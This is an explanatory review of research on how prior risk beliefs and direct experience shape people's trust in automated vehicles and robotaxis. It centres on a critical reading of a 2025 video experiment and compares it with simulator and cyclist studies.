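# Experience and prior risk beliefs as sources of trust in automated vehicles

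## Trust in driving automation and where it comes from

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes itself for some or all of a trip. People trust one when they expect it to serve their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. This trust affects whether they use the automation and how closely they watch it while it drives. People form some of their trust from news, advertising and acquaintances before they sit in such a car, and they revise it when they see the car drive. How much prior beliefs and experience each contribute is an open question. Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, showed 70 people videos of automated cars and concluded that trust might be "more experience-based than shaped by prior beliefs".

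A first ride in a robotaxi, a taxi with no driver, can set experience against prior beliefs about risk. A person in San Francisco might have read two articles about Waymo, a company that runs such taxis. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* on a CNN investigation into disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. In November, Hawkins (2026) listed mistakes by the company's cars in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, including some that a software fix had not corrected. The person books a five-mile trip anyway, and nothing goes wrong. The car keeps to its lane, yields to a cyclist and stops at the right door. How much should the passenger now trust the car, given both the articles and the ride?

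A single ride is very weak evidence about how often a car crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study covering roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers. A five-mile trip would end in a crash about 6 times in a million at the lower rate and about 20 times in a million at the higher rate, so a trip without a crash is almost certain either way. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, a passenger would need to ride about 250,000 miles without a crash before the odds in favour of the lower rate doubled. A single smooth ride does rule out a car that swerves every few minutes, but it can't rule out one that crashes three times as often as Waymo's.

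The news is a poor guide for a different reason. Readers tend to remember the incidents and forget the miles driven, but five bad incidents in fifty thousand miles is a much higher rate than five in fifty million. Passengers can't learn much from either the articles or the ride about what the car can do, which is what their trust should depend on. Only studies of people can show what their trust does depend on.

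### Who is driving

The passenger's position differs from that of most people who use driving automation today. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 to 5, which *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) explains by the work they leave to the human. At Level 2, supervised assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but the human counts as the driver throughout and must watch the road. At Level 3, conditional automation, the human may do something else until the car signals that they must resume control (a take-over request). *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) adds that Level 3 drivers must also notice certain vehicle failures for themselves. The first Level 3 car went on sale in 2022. A robotaxi is an example of Level 4. It drives only in certain places and conditions, but there it does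 not depend on the passenger at all.

A robotaxi passenger's main decision is whether to get in, while a driver with Level 2 assistance decides every few seconds whether to look up or brake.

### Trust, belief and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when they face "uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent may be a person or a machine. A passenger who could work out in advance what the car would do at every junction would face no uncertainty and so would not need trust. Lee and See hold that trust guides people when a system is too complex for them to understand completely. Vulnerability means that the person also has something at stake. Someone watching a robotaxi turn left from a balcony may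 be as unsure as its passenger about what it will do, but only the passenger depends on the car and could be hurt.

Lee and See also treat trust as an attitude. They borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. A prior risk belief comes before trust in this sequence. It is a belief, held before the drive, about how likely and how severe harm from automated vehicles is. Reliance comes at the end and is behaviour that leaves the task to the system, such as looking away from the road or not intervening.

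Distinguishing trust from reliance matters in practice because people do not always use a system they trust. A driver may, for example, have no time to switch it on. Ebinger and colleagues cite several studies that found a correlation between drivers' trust and how much they monitored the road, and others that found none. Perceived risk enters Lee and See's model twice. It can inform trust as a belief, and, along with trust, workload and self-confidence, it helps determine whether a person intends to rely on the machine. A parent could therefore trust a robotaxi fairly well but still see too much risk to send a child to school in it.

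### Layers of trust

Many studies of automated cars have adopted Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, which divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Walker and colleagues list age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on it. Situational trust is trust in the system in a particular situation, such as overtaking in heavy rain, and it varies with the road, the weather, the car's behaviour and the person's self-confidence at that moment. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that the third layer, learned trust, has two parts. Initial learned trust is the trust a person forms in a kind of system from information, before using it. Dynamic learned trust is trust as the person revises it while using or watching the system.

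Prior risk belief falls mainly under initial learned trust. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites a study in which people who saw a greater safety risk in automated vehicles had less initial learned trust, while those who thought the vehicles useful had more. This association cannot show whether the risk belief or the distrust came first, since people who distrust a car for other reasons may also rate it as dangerous. Disposition probably also plays some part. According to Lee and See, a person's general readiness to trust affects how they interpret new information, so two people who read the same crash report may form different beliefs.

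Experience works through situational and dynamic learned trust. People judge each event on the road, and these judgements accumulate into a more general view of the car.

Walker and colleagues complain that researchers interpret situational and learned trust differently or treat them as the same. They propose a simpler division between expectations (dispositional and initial learned trust) and calibration (situational and dynamic learned trust), though they note that a driver's initial and dynamic learned trust coincide at the moment of first use. Avetisyan and colleagues describe learned trust as the product of direct experience. They count perceived risk, meaning how dangerous a person judges a drive to be, among the influences on situational trust. Their description has no separate layer for what people read before the drive, so the influence of that reading is easy to overlook.

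### The feedback loop

Once a person starts to use an automated car, their trust develops in a loop. Their expectations set their initial trust, which affects how much they rely on the car. How much they rely on it affects what they see it do, and what they see changes their expectations and therefore their trust.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the loop with a road study by Beggiato and colleagues of 15 first-time users of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. The drivers read the relevant part of the owner's manual and then drove a fixed route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first session and levelled off after the fifth. As they gained experience, their understanding of the system no longer included limitations that the manual had correctly described but that they had never encountered on the road.

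The contest between starting belief and experience can take a simple mathematical form. Lee and See report, from experiments on automated process control, that a first-order differential equation can account for the change of trust over time, and that a time-series model of this type explained between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. The simplest equation of the kind is

dT/dt = (P − T)/τ

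where T is trust, P is the level of trust that the observed performance would support, and τ, the time constant, expresses how slowly trust adjusts. If P stays the same, the solution is

T(t) = P + (T₀ − P)e^(−t/τ)

Here T₀ is trust at the start of the first drive. Prior risk belief acts through T₀, and its effect fades exponentially. About 37% of the original gap between T₀ and P remains after one time constant, and about 5% after three. If trust in cars behaved like this, it would eventually depend on experience alone, whatever people had read, and the only open question would be how long that took.

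Belief probably does more than set the starting point, and most of the reasons for thinking so come from Lee and See. People tend not to use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust has no chance to grow. A small difference in initial trust might lead one person to switch the automation on and another to keep manual control, after which the first person's trust rises and the second's may decline. Belief also affects how people interpret what they observe. Someone who expects perfection may give up on a system after finding it merely good. People also monitor a highly trusted system less often, and their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. In the equation, belief then shifts P as well as T₀, or it keeps people from gaining the experience that would change their trust. An experiment that gives every participant the same drive takes away the choice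 of whether to use the system, and so removes one of the routes by which belief could matter.

Hearsay can offset experience. People respond more slowly to a warning system when it produces false alarms. In an experiment by Bliss and colleagues, which Lee and See cite, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this slowing.

### Calibration, and the cost of getting it wrong

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust", though many later researchers prefer "undertrust" for the latter. Trust should match capabilities in particular conditions as well as on average. If fog impairs a car's sensors, a driver who trusts the car equally in sunshine and in fog has the wrong level of trust in at least one of those conditions.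 For this reason, Walker and colleagues want researchers to measure experience by the range of situations a person has met, not just by hours or miles. By that standard, the San Francisco passenger would still be fairly inexperienced after a hundred uneventful repeats of the same trip.

Lee and See describe a classic case of overtrust, in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The corresponding danger on the road, according to *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, is that a driver fails to take over when the system fails. Ignorance of a system's limitations seems to contribute to overtrust. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* cites a survey in which drivers who did not know the limitations of adaptive cruise control,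 or were unsure of them, were more willing to use it in situations it could not handle.

The harm from undertrust is less noticeable because people forgo a benefit and nothing visibly goes wrong. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) argues that people's illusion of being above-average drivers is slowing the adoption of vehicles that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. This is an opinion essay, but the mechanism fits Lee and See's report that operators with high self-confidence and little trust in the system are inclined to keep control themselves.

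Whether overtrust or undertrust is worse depends on the level of automation. Walker and colleagues consider overtrust a serious safety problem at the lower levels, where a human must supervise. At the higher levels, where no one has to take over, they see undertrust as the main risk but a less serious one. The claim that undertrust is less serious is debatable. A person who turns down a robotaxi usually loses little, but the total loss across a population is large if Slotkin's estimate is anywhere near right. That estimate assumes that the cars would stay as safe if there were many more of them.

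What trainers, companies and public authorities should do depends partly on whether prior beliefs or experience affect trust more. If experience dominates, a dealer's warning at handover will lose its effect over months of uneventful driving, as the manual's warnings did for Beggiato's drivers. Users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems would then need reminders, or practice drives in which they encounter the systems' limits. Lee and See recommend teaching people how reliable the automation is, how it works and what its designers intended it for, and they want training and retraining to take account of gossip. They advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

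If prior beliefs survive the first few rides, publicity matters more, and it would be worth considerable effort to give people accurate figures before their first ride. However, Lee and See note that specific instances and striking images stir people's feelings more than abstract data do, and a crash rate per million miles is highly abstract.

A company bringing robotaxis to a new city could offer free rides, the obvious strategy if experience is the main source of trust, but these would reach only people willing to take them. If the loop works as Lee and See describe, the most distrustful residents will decline them and keep the opinion they already had.

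## The 2025 experiment that compared errors with risk information

In April 2025 Avetisyan and colleagues published an experiment that separately varied what people heard about automated vehicles and what they then saw one do. Seventy people took part, 42 men and 28 women, most of them university students or other young adults. The researchers divided them into three groups. The high-risk group watched a video about how often automated vehicles crash, the low-risk group watched one about the lives these vehicles could save, and the control group received no information. Everyone then watched recordings of two real rides, one in which the car made errors and one in which it drove well.

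Any test of the risk information therefore compares separate groups of about 23 people, while any test of the driving compares each person's two sets of ratings.

The same lead author, with her name spelled Avetisian, had used a simpler design three years earlier. In *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles*, Avetisian, Ayoub and Zhou gave 105 online participants one of the same two scripts to read as text. Those who read the unfavourable script then watched an automated car crash into an overturned lorry, while those who read the favourable one watched eight recordings of automated cars handling a situation well. People who watched the crash reported less trust, but they had all read the unfavourable script too, so the study could not show how much the scripts and the videos each contributed. In the 2025 experiment, participants could hear bad news and then see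 a good drive, which is roughly the position of the San Francisco passenger who had read about Waymo's mistakes.

### The scripts

Viewers in the high-risk group learned that self-driving vehicles have 9.1 accidents per million miles and human-driven vehicles 4.1. They also learned that self-driving vehicles' crashes cause more injuries on average (0.36 per crash, against 0.25), but that these injuries are less serious. Multiplying the accident and injury rates gives about 3.3 injuries per million miles for self-driving vehicles and 1.0 for human-driven vehicles. The "high-risk" message was therefore mixed, since the injuries were more frequent but less serious.

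The figures match those of Schoettle and Sivak (2015), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, but the script omits several qualifications. The study covered only 11 crashes in about 1.2 million miles of driving, nearly all of it by Google's test cars. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the self-driving rate ran from 4.5 to 16.3 per million miles and overlapped with the interval for human drivers (3.5 to 4.7). Schoettle and Sivak said they could not rule out that the self-driving rate was lower. They also found that the drivers of the other vehicles were at fault in all 11 crashes.

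More recent data point the other way, at least for Waymo. The 50-million-mile study that favoured Waymo's cars over human drivers came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), whose *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The data run from 2021 to 2024, according to the news site Smart Cities Dive. So by 2025 the high-risk script was probably wrong about the company whose car appears in the error-free clip, although the researchers could not have known the result, which came out in 2026.

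The low-risk group heard that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, that self-driving vehicles could remove this error, and that more than 35,000 people die on American roads each year. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had removed the 94% figure from its materials in January 2022, days after the head of the country's transport accident investigator criticised it in public, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022). Even if the figure were correct, it concerns human drivers and does not show how often automated cars make errors of their own. The low-risk script contains no crash rate for automated vehicles.

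Inaccurate information can still change what people believe, so these faults do not invalidate the comparison between the groups. They matter more when applying the result to public information, because no participant received an accurate account of the risk.

### The clips and the order of measurement

In the error clip, an automated car failed to find its way through a construction zone. It hesitated at an intersection with a closed lane, turned abruptly and stopped, partly blocking the road. Remote support staff gave it incorrect guidance, and the car did not clearly explain to its passenger why it needed help. The researchers mention no collision. In the error-free clip, a Waymo robotaxi drove smoothly past parked cars and pedestrians, obeyed traffic laws and finished the trip sooner than expected. The researchers divided their physiological recordings into ten-second segments. Judging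 by the number of segments, the error clip lasted about 14 minutes and the error-free clip about 12.

The printed description of the error clip refers to "dangerous situations for passengers". If participants received this description too, they got risk information along with the clip.

Participants rated their dispositional trust before they received any information. After the video, they filled in a ten-item questionnaire on initial learned trust, which the control group completed without watching anything. Participants then watched the first clip, gave a set of ratings, took a one-minute break, watched the second clip and repeated the ratings. Some saw the error clip first and others the error-free clip, so that the order would not bias the comparison.

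Each set of ratings after a clip covered trust, perceived risk and 19 emotions. The researchers measured trust after the clips with a different questionnaire from the one they used before, the six-item Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving (STS-AD), so the change in a participant's trust can't be calculated by simply subtracting the earlier score from the later one. Participants rated perceived risk only after the clips, so it has no earlier score.

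### Results

The risk information had a large effect at first. The three groups began with similar dispositional trust (F(2,67) = 0.54, p = .585), but their initial learned trust differed after the videos (F(2,67) = 24.94, p < .001, η² = 0.426). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and chance alone tends to produce a value near 1. Eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation in scores associated with group membership, here about 43%. The high-risk group trusted automated vehicles less than the control group did (p = .017), and the low-risk group trusted them more (p < .001).

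After the clips, the groups were close together again. The table gives the average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets for trust.

| Clip | Information | Trust | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With errors | None (control) | 3.39 (0.95) | 5.40 |
| With errors | High-risk | 3.22 (0.70) | 5.22 |
| With errors | Low-risk | 3.49 (0.96) | 4.99 |
| Without errors | None (control) | 5.18 (0.89) | 3.86 |
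| Without errors | High-risk | 5.12 (0.61) | 3.94 |
| Without errors | Low-risk | 5.35 (0.55) | 3.66 |

In every group, trust was 1.8 to 1.9 points higher after the error-free clip than after the error clip. The low-risk group's average exceeded the high-risk group's by only 0.27 points after the error clip and 0.23 after the error-free clip. Trust was highest in the low-risk group and lowest in the high-risk group both times, as expected from the risk information, but differences this small could easily arise by chance in groups of about 23.

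The researchers tested these differences with a linear mixed-effects model, a form of regression that accounts for each person giving two sets of ratings. Information had no significant effect on trust (β = −0.04, p = .745). Error-free driving raised trust by about 1.85 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.09), nearly a third of the scale's range.

The model also controlled for several other variables, including initial learned trust, which significantly predicted trust after the clips (p < .01). The paper gives the coefficient as −0.249 but describes the relationship as positive, so the minus sign is presumably a mistake. If so, people who had more trust before the clips still had somewhat more afterwards. This casts some doubt on the idea that the clips wiped out what came before, because the information had changed initial learned trust. Holding that trust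 constant may hide any effect the information had through it.

The clip also affected perceived risk, which was much higher after the error clip (F(1,67) = 81.28, p < .001, η² = 0.548), while the information made no significant difference (F(2,67) = 0.59, p = .555). Avetisyan and colleagues noted that perceived risk rose more between the clips in the control group than in the high-risk group, by 1.54 points against 1.28, and suggested that earlier risk information might soften the impact of errors. The data offer little support for this. If a warning prepares people for errors, the low-risk group, which had heard only good news, should have had the largest rise. Its rating rose by 1.33 points, almost the same as the high-risk group's, and the test for an interaction between clip and information gave an F of only 0.28.

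The researchers also examined whether the driving affected trust through emotions. Confidence, a cluster of ratings that included feeling secure and happy, accounted for 46.7% of the effect, and reduced anxiety for 17.7%. But participants rated their emotions and trust together after each clip, so this analysis can't establish that the emotions came first.

### The conclusion as an argument

Avetisyan and colleagues concluded that a car's performance in front of people matters more to their trust than the beliefs about risk they bring with them. They put this more boldly in the discussion than in the abstract: a heading there has performance dominating risk perception. They do not lay out the reasoning step by step, but it needs five premises:

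1. The information changed participants' beliefs about risk.
2. Watching the clips was experience of the system.
3. The ratings after the clips measured trust.
4. The clip affected trust, and the information no longer did.
5. Comparing these two effects shows which influence weighs more.

The conclusion fails if any premise is false. If premise 1 is false, the experiment compared driving with something other than prior belief. Premise 2 is open to doubt because participants sat in a laboratory and watched somebody else's ride, at no risk to themselves. Premise 3 would fail if people who had just watched a car block a road were mainly rating the drive poorly.

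The evidence for premise 4 is uneven. The clip had a large effect with a narrow confidence interval, so there is no serious doubt that what people watched changed their ratings. The claim about the information is less well supported because it rests on a non-significant result, and a small study can miss a modest effect. Premise 5 instead concerns how to interpret the results. The researchers chose how alarming to make the script and how badly the car would drive, and pairing a mild script with a terrible drive would make experience look powerful in almost any sample.

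Avetisyan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their sample consisted mainly of students and young adults, and they expect that older people or more experienced drivers might react differently. Their data give a slight hint of this, since each additional year of driving experience was associated with about 0.04 points less trust, though the result fell just short of significance (p = .065). If that slope were real and held over a lifetime, someone with thirty more years of driving experience would rate the same clips more than a point lower, which is over half the effect of the errors. The study can't establish whether it holds, because its participants were mostly young.

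They also admit that the drives were short, which may have favoured immediate experience over earlier beliefs, and they call for studies that follow people over time. Those studies would need to extend people's exposure to risk information as well as the driving. In this experiment, the effect of a video watched in the same session stood in for prior belief, whereas a real passenger's beliefs may come from years of headlines and conversations.

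### Did the scripts change beliefs about risk?

The first result was large, but it concerns trust, so it does not establish Premise 1. The researchers did not ask participants what they believed about risk before the clips. They call the information factor "risk perception" throughout the paper, and so assume that the videos changed how risky people thought automated vehicles were.

The ten-item questionnaire comes from their earlier work on trust, and *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) lists the items. Two concern safety: whether the respondent would feel safe in a self-driving vehicle, and whether the system provides more safety. The other eight cover matters such as trusting the vehicle's decisions, keeping manual control, and handing over the driving when tired or bored or when the weather is bad. No item covers how likely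 an accident is or how badly it would hurt anyone, which are the subjects of prior risk beliefs.

A person's score on this questionnaire could therefore rise without any change in their beliefs about accidents. Someone who has just watched a video praising the lifesaving potential of automated vehicles may like the technology more and be more willing to let it drive on a dull road. The two scripts also differ in more than the level of risk. One gives accident rates for self-driving vehicles and compares the present record of two kinds of vehicle. The other gives no such rates and describes what a technology might achieve. Participants filled in the questionnaire straight after the video, so they may also have guessed what the researchers expected.

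When Avetisian and colleagues presented the same wording as text in the 2022 survey, initial learned trust did not differ significantly between those who read the favourable script and those who read the unfavourable one (p = .429). They suggested that the information was too general for people to feel much difference. That explanation fits badly with the 2025 result, in which the same information had a very large effect. If the facts in the scripts had caused that effect, reading them should have had some effect too. Perhaps the pictures or tone of the videos mattered more than the figures. The online participants, who received $2.50 for about 17 minutes, may also have read carelessly, although the survey included attention checks.

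Premise 1 is probably true in a weak form. The high-risk video was almost entirely about crashes and injuries, and it lowered trust below the level of people who had watched no video. This is hard to explain unless at least some viewers concluded that automated vehicles were more dangerous than they had thought.

How much the scripts changed beliefs about risk is unknown, and this affects the interpretation of all the later results. For example, the published results fit two explanations of why the groups gave similar ratings of perceived risk after the clips. The scripts may have changed beliefs about risk a great deal, and a quarter of an hour of watching may then have largely overridden those beliefs. Alternatively, the scripts may have changed people's general attitude to automated vehicles but hardly affected their beliefs about danger, so that the groups never disagreed much about risk.

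The researchers could have helped to separate them by asking each participant, before the first clip, to estimate how many crashes automated and human-driven vehicles have per million miles and how serious the injuries usually are. The high-risk group had just heard crash figures, so its answers would also have shown how many people believed those figures.

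## Beliefs about risk formed before the first drive

Most people have some idea of how dangerous automated cars are long before they ride in one. Avetisyan and colleagues tried to create such an idea with a short video, and it made no significant difference to the ratings people gave after the clips. In several other experiments, what people heard beforehand still mattered during the drive. But the researchers in those experiments often told drivers what a system could not do rather than how often it crashes, and these two kinds of information can affect trust in opposite ways.

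### One driver, four measures

Ruth, an imaginary retired engineer, has just bought a car with Level 2 assistance. She has worked with machines all her life and expects most of them to do their job, so her dispositional trust is high. Her prior risk belief is also high, because years of news reports have convinced her that automated cars crash more often than human drivers and that people die in these crashes. She has not opened the owner's manual and doesn't know that her adaptive cruise control may fail to brake for a stationary vehicle, so her knowledge of the system's limits is poor. On her first drive with the system, the motorway is dry and nearly empty. She feels safe, so her perceived risk is low.

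Ruth's score on one of these measures does not determine her scores on the others. Reading the manual would teach her about stationary vehicles, but she might still think that automated cars crash a lot. Learning the accurate national crash rate might have calmed her before she set off without teaching her anything about her own car's sensors. If a lorry cut in front of her, her perceived risk would jump for a few seconds, but her general readiness to trust machines would probably remain.

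In *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) make a similar distinction between "static knowledge" and an "internal mental model". Static knowledge is an understanding of the system that someone deliberately gives the driver before the drive, for example through an owner's manual. An internal mental model is the notion a person brings to the first use without having tried to understand the system, and it comes from sources such as the media and word of mouth. In these terms, Ruth has a strong internal mental model and almost no static knowledge. The term "internal mental model" is a little confusing, since other researchers use "mental model" for any understanding of how a system works, including a correct one.

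Some evidence suggests that general trust in machines and trust in automated cars are separate. Vlakveld, van der Kint and Hagenzieker (2020), in *Cyclists’ intentions to yield for automated cars at intersections*, asked 1,009 Dutch cyclists about both. The general statements included "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to". A factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer similarly, separated the statements about technology from those about automated cars. Cyclists with less trust of either kind were more inclined to slow down for an automated car when they had right of way, but the correlation was 0.37 for trust in automated cars and only 0.16 for trust in technology. A person's attitude to machines in general is therefore a fairly weak guide to how they will react to an automated car. The cyclists answered these questions at the end of the experiment, so what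 they had watched may have influenced their answers.

Knowing a system's limits also differs from trusting it. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) studied how drivers responded when the cruise control failed. They found that drivers' mental model of the system influenced their reaction, but found no effect of their trust in it. The study had only 26 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust. Still, the result suggests that teaching drivers about a system's limits may do more than raise or lower their trust.

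*No Risk No Trust* (2019) further divides perceived risk into situational risk, roughly the danger of the road situation, and relational risk, roughly the danger of depending on the car in that situation. Ruth might judge a crowded junction to be dangerous for any driver. Whether she also sees a danger in leaving the junction to the car depends on what she thinks the car can do, so her prior beliefs about automated cars ought to affect the relational risk she perceives.

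### Information that lasted into the drive

Introductory information about an automated car can affect what drivers do in an emergency several minutes later. In a simulator experiment published in 2018, researchers gave 40 drivers information about a Level 3 car that was meant to raise trust in one group and lower it in the other. Everyone then spent 17 minutes on a motorway and encountered three situations. Taking over from the car was optional in the first and third, but in the second, drivers had to take over to avoid a collision. Between these situations they did a task unrelated to driving, and the researchers recorded where they looked.

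The introductions produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. Drivers in the trust-raised group looked less at the road and the instruments and more at their task. In the emergency, they took control an average of 1,154 milliseconds later than the trust-lowered group, enough time for a car at 100 km/h to travel about 32 metres. Their minimum time to collision was 933 milliseconds shorter. Six drivers in the trust-raised group hit the obstacle, and none in the trust-lowered group did. If there were 20 drivers in each group and the introductions made no difference, all six collisions would fall in the trust-raised group only about 1% of the time.

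According to the researchers' summary, the trust-raised group had higher odds of overruling the automation in the two optional situations, by a factor of 3.65 in one and 5 in the other. This is puzzling because people who trust a car more would normally overrule it less, and these drivers had also been watching the road less. The groups may be reversed in the summary, so glances, take-over times and collisions are a safer basis for conclusions.

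These drivers could choose where to look, unlike Avetisyan and colleagues' participants. A driver who trusts the car enough to look away from the road sees less of what might correct that trust, so the feedback loop that Lee and See describe can preserve the effect of an introduction. Someone watching a film of a car stuck in a construction zone has nothing else to look at and will probably notice the error whatever they heard before.

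The experiment is less informative about prior risk beliefs. Information meant to raise or lower trust can work through beliefs about how often a car crashes, how competent the system is, or how closely the driver needs to watch it. Because the experiment compared a group given trust-raising information with one given trust-lowering information, it also can't show which had the larger effect.

*No Risk No Trust* links introductory information to perceived risk more directly. In its second experiment, the researchers varied both what participants read about the automation's reliability and how risky the driving situation was. Participants reported the most trust and the least relational risk when they had read about a highly reliable system and were driving in a low-risk situation. So both the introduction and the driving situation affected how much danger people saw in depending on the car.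 Avetisyan and colleagues found no such effect of information on perceived risk. Their scripts described automated vehicles in general, and a participant could easily have believed the crash figures and still judged that the particular car in the clip was driving well. It is harder to separate the two judgments when the information is about the reliability of the specific system being used.

The study of Dutch cyclists is the largest test of information about danger. Vlakveld and colleagues showed each cyclist one of three videos, all about a minute long. The positive video stressed that automated vehicles would benefit road safety. Viewers of the negative video heard that the technology still had serious shortcomings and that a crash with an automated vehicle had already killed an unprotected road user (someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist). The neutral video covered the history of the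 idea and how many years such vehicles would take to dominate the roads.

The cyclists then watched 15 short animations shown from a cyclist's point of view. In each, they approached an intersection where they had the right of way, and a car approached at the same time. The animation stopped before either had slowed down, and the cyclist chose between slowing down and riding on. The car was conventional, automated, or automated with a green "GO" sign on its roof, which meant it had detected the cyclist and was about to yield. The table gives the share of conflicts in which cyclists chose to slow down, averaged over three versions of the animations that stopped at different moments.

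| Approaching car | After negative video | After neutral video | After positive video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 32% | 30% | 31% |
| Automated | 48% | 38% | 38% |
| Automated with "GO" sign | 29% | 23% | 19% |

The negative video had almost no effect on how cyclists treated conventional cars, which suggests that it didn't simply make them nervous, since nervous cyclists would have slowed down more for every car. The interaction between the type of car and the type of video was significant (F = 5.84, p < .001). Vlakveld and colleagues also asked the cyclists what they thought the car would do, which is close to a measure of belief about danger. Across all three types of car, cyclists expected the car to slow down in about 75% of conflicts after the negative video and 82% after the positive one.

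The effect here seems to have come mostly from the bad news, since slowing down did not differ significantly between the neutral and positive videos. In Avetisyan and colleagues' experiment, the favourable video moved initial learned trust further from the control group's level than the unfavourable one did. Together, the two studies don't support any simple rule about whether good or bad news has more influence. The influence may depend on how worried people already were, because a reassuring video can do little to reassure people who were not worried.

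The cyclist study has an important limitation as evidence about experience, because every animation stopped before the cyclists could find out whether the car would yield. The information from the videos kept its effect through 15 clips, but nothing in those clips could have confirmed or refuted it. The whole session also took only about 15 minutes. The "GO" sign was the closest thing to new evidence about the car, and cyclists would have slowed down in 24% of conflicts with it and 41% without it, averaged over the three videos. Even so, cyclists who had watched the negative video were more cautious about cars with the sign than those who had watched the positive one.

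Information given before the first drive does not always change trust. Feldhütter, Gold and colleagues (2016), in *Trust in Automation as a Matter of Media Influence and Experience*, gave participants two newspaper articles and an online video about highly automated driving. One article covered possible risks and technical limits. In the other, a journalist described riding in a prototype, nervously at first and then with growing confidence. Participants then spent 45 minutes in a simulator, where a broken-down vehicle blocked their lane five times and they had six seconds to take over each time. On the same questionnaire, average trust among the 28 people in the analysis was 4.88 out of 7 at the start, 5.10 after the articles and video, and 5.12 after the drive. Neither the media nor the drive changed trust significantly.

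This result makes it hard to argue that belief matters more than experience, or the reverse. The media material was deliberately neutral, so its good and bad news may have cancelled out. The same could be true of the drive, in which long stretches of competent driving alternated with urgent requests for help. The material did affect other attitudes, as participants expected less comfort and more discomfort from the automation after reading and watching it. Without a comparison group, however, it is impossible to tell how the ratings would have changed if people had only filled in the questionnaire again.

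At the start, women's average trust was 0.85 points lower than men's. The gap was 0.78 after the articles and video and 0.34 after the 45-minute simulator drive, when it was no longer significant. Because participants brought this difference with them, it is closer to a real prior attitude than anything a researcher creates with a script. The gap shrank more after the drive than after the articles and video, but with 14 women and 14 men this is only a hint, and the gap may have reflected dispositional trust or interest in technology as much as beliefs about risk.

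Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, tested whether the wording of information about a system's reliability affects trust. Thirty people each took 16 short drives in a simulator, through fog to an intersection, where the system advised them either to brake or to go straight on. The advice was always right for one group of ten, right three times in four for another, and right half the time for the third. Before each drive, participants read a line giving either the chance that the drive would succeed or the chance that it would fail. Those whose advice was always right, for example, read that the chance of success was "absolutely high" or that the chance of failure was "absolutely low".

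The wording had no significant effect on trust (p = .092). Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.47 after the positive wording and 3.56 after the negative wording, the opposite of the expected direction. This is weak evidence about whether risk information matters, because both versions conveyed the same facts. Several participants told the researchers they had not noticed a difference, and one had become numb to the messages by the last few drives.

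Reliability, on the other hand, had a large effect. Average trust was 4.05 with perfect advice, 3.40 when a quarter of the advice was wrong and 3.09 when half was. But experience and belief changed together. People who received perfect advice also read that the system was almost certain to succeed, and people who received poor advice read that it would probably fail, so the experiment can't separate the effect of what they read from the effect of what they saw. The analysis also treated the 480 sets of ratings as independent, although each person supplied 16 of them, so the comparison between groups of ten is less precise than the published test implies.

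### Information that changed what an error did to trust

Information can matter even if it does not shift the average level of trust for long. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes a simulator experiment. It was part of the same project as the road study in which 15 drivers gradually forgot system limits they had never encountered. The researchers selected 51 drivers from 396 applicants for the simulator experiment and formed three matched groups of 17. Every driver used the same adaptive cruise control on the same 56-kilometre stretch of motorway three times within six weeks.

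The groups differed only in how the researchers had described the system to them. One description was correct, an idealised one left out the problems that drivers would encounter, and an overcritical one added problems that never occurred.

With the correct description, trust rose steadily over the three drives, even though the drivers encountered the system's limits. With the overcritical description, trust started lower but followed the same upward trend. Drivers with the idealised description lost trust continually and did not regain it. They encountered the same limits as the correctly informed drivers but had not been told to expect them.

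This is hard to reconcile with the idea that prior belief only sets a starting point. In the simple equation for trust, prior belief affects only T₀, and its influence fades as trust approaches P, the level that performance supports. The overcritical group fits this equation reasonably well, since its false expectations lowered T₀ and the drives then raised its trust. But the idealised group's trust moved in the opposite direction from the correctly informed group's during identical drives, so P must have depended on what drivers had read as well as on how the system performed.

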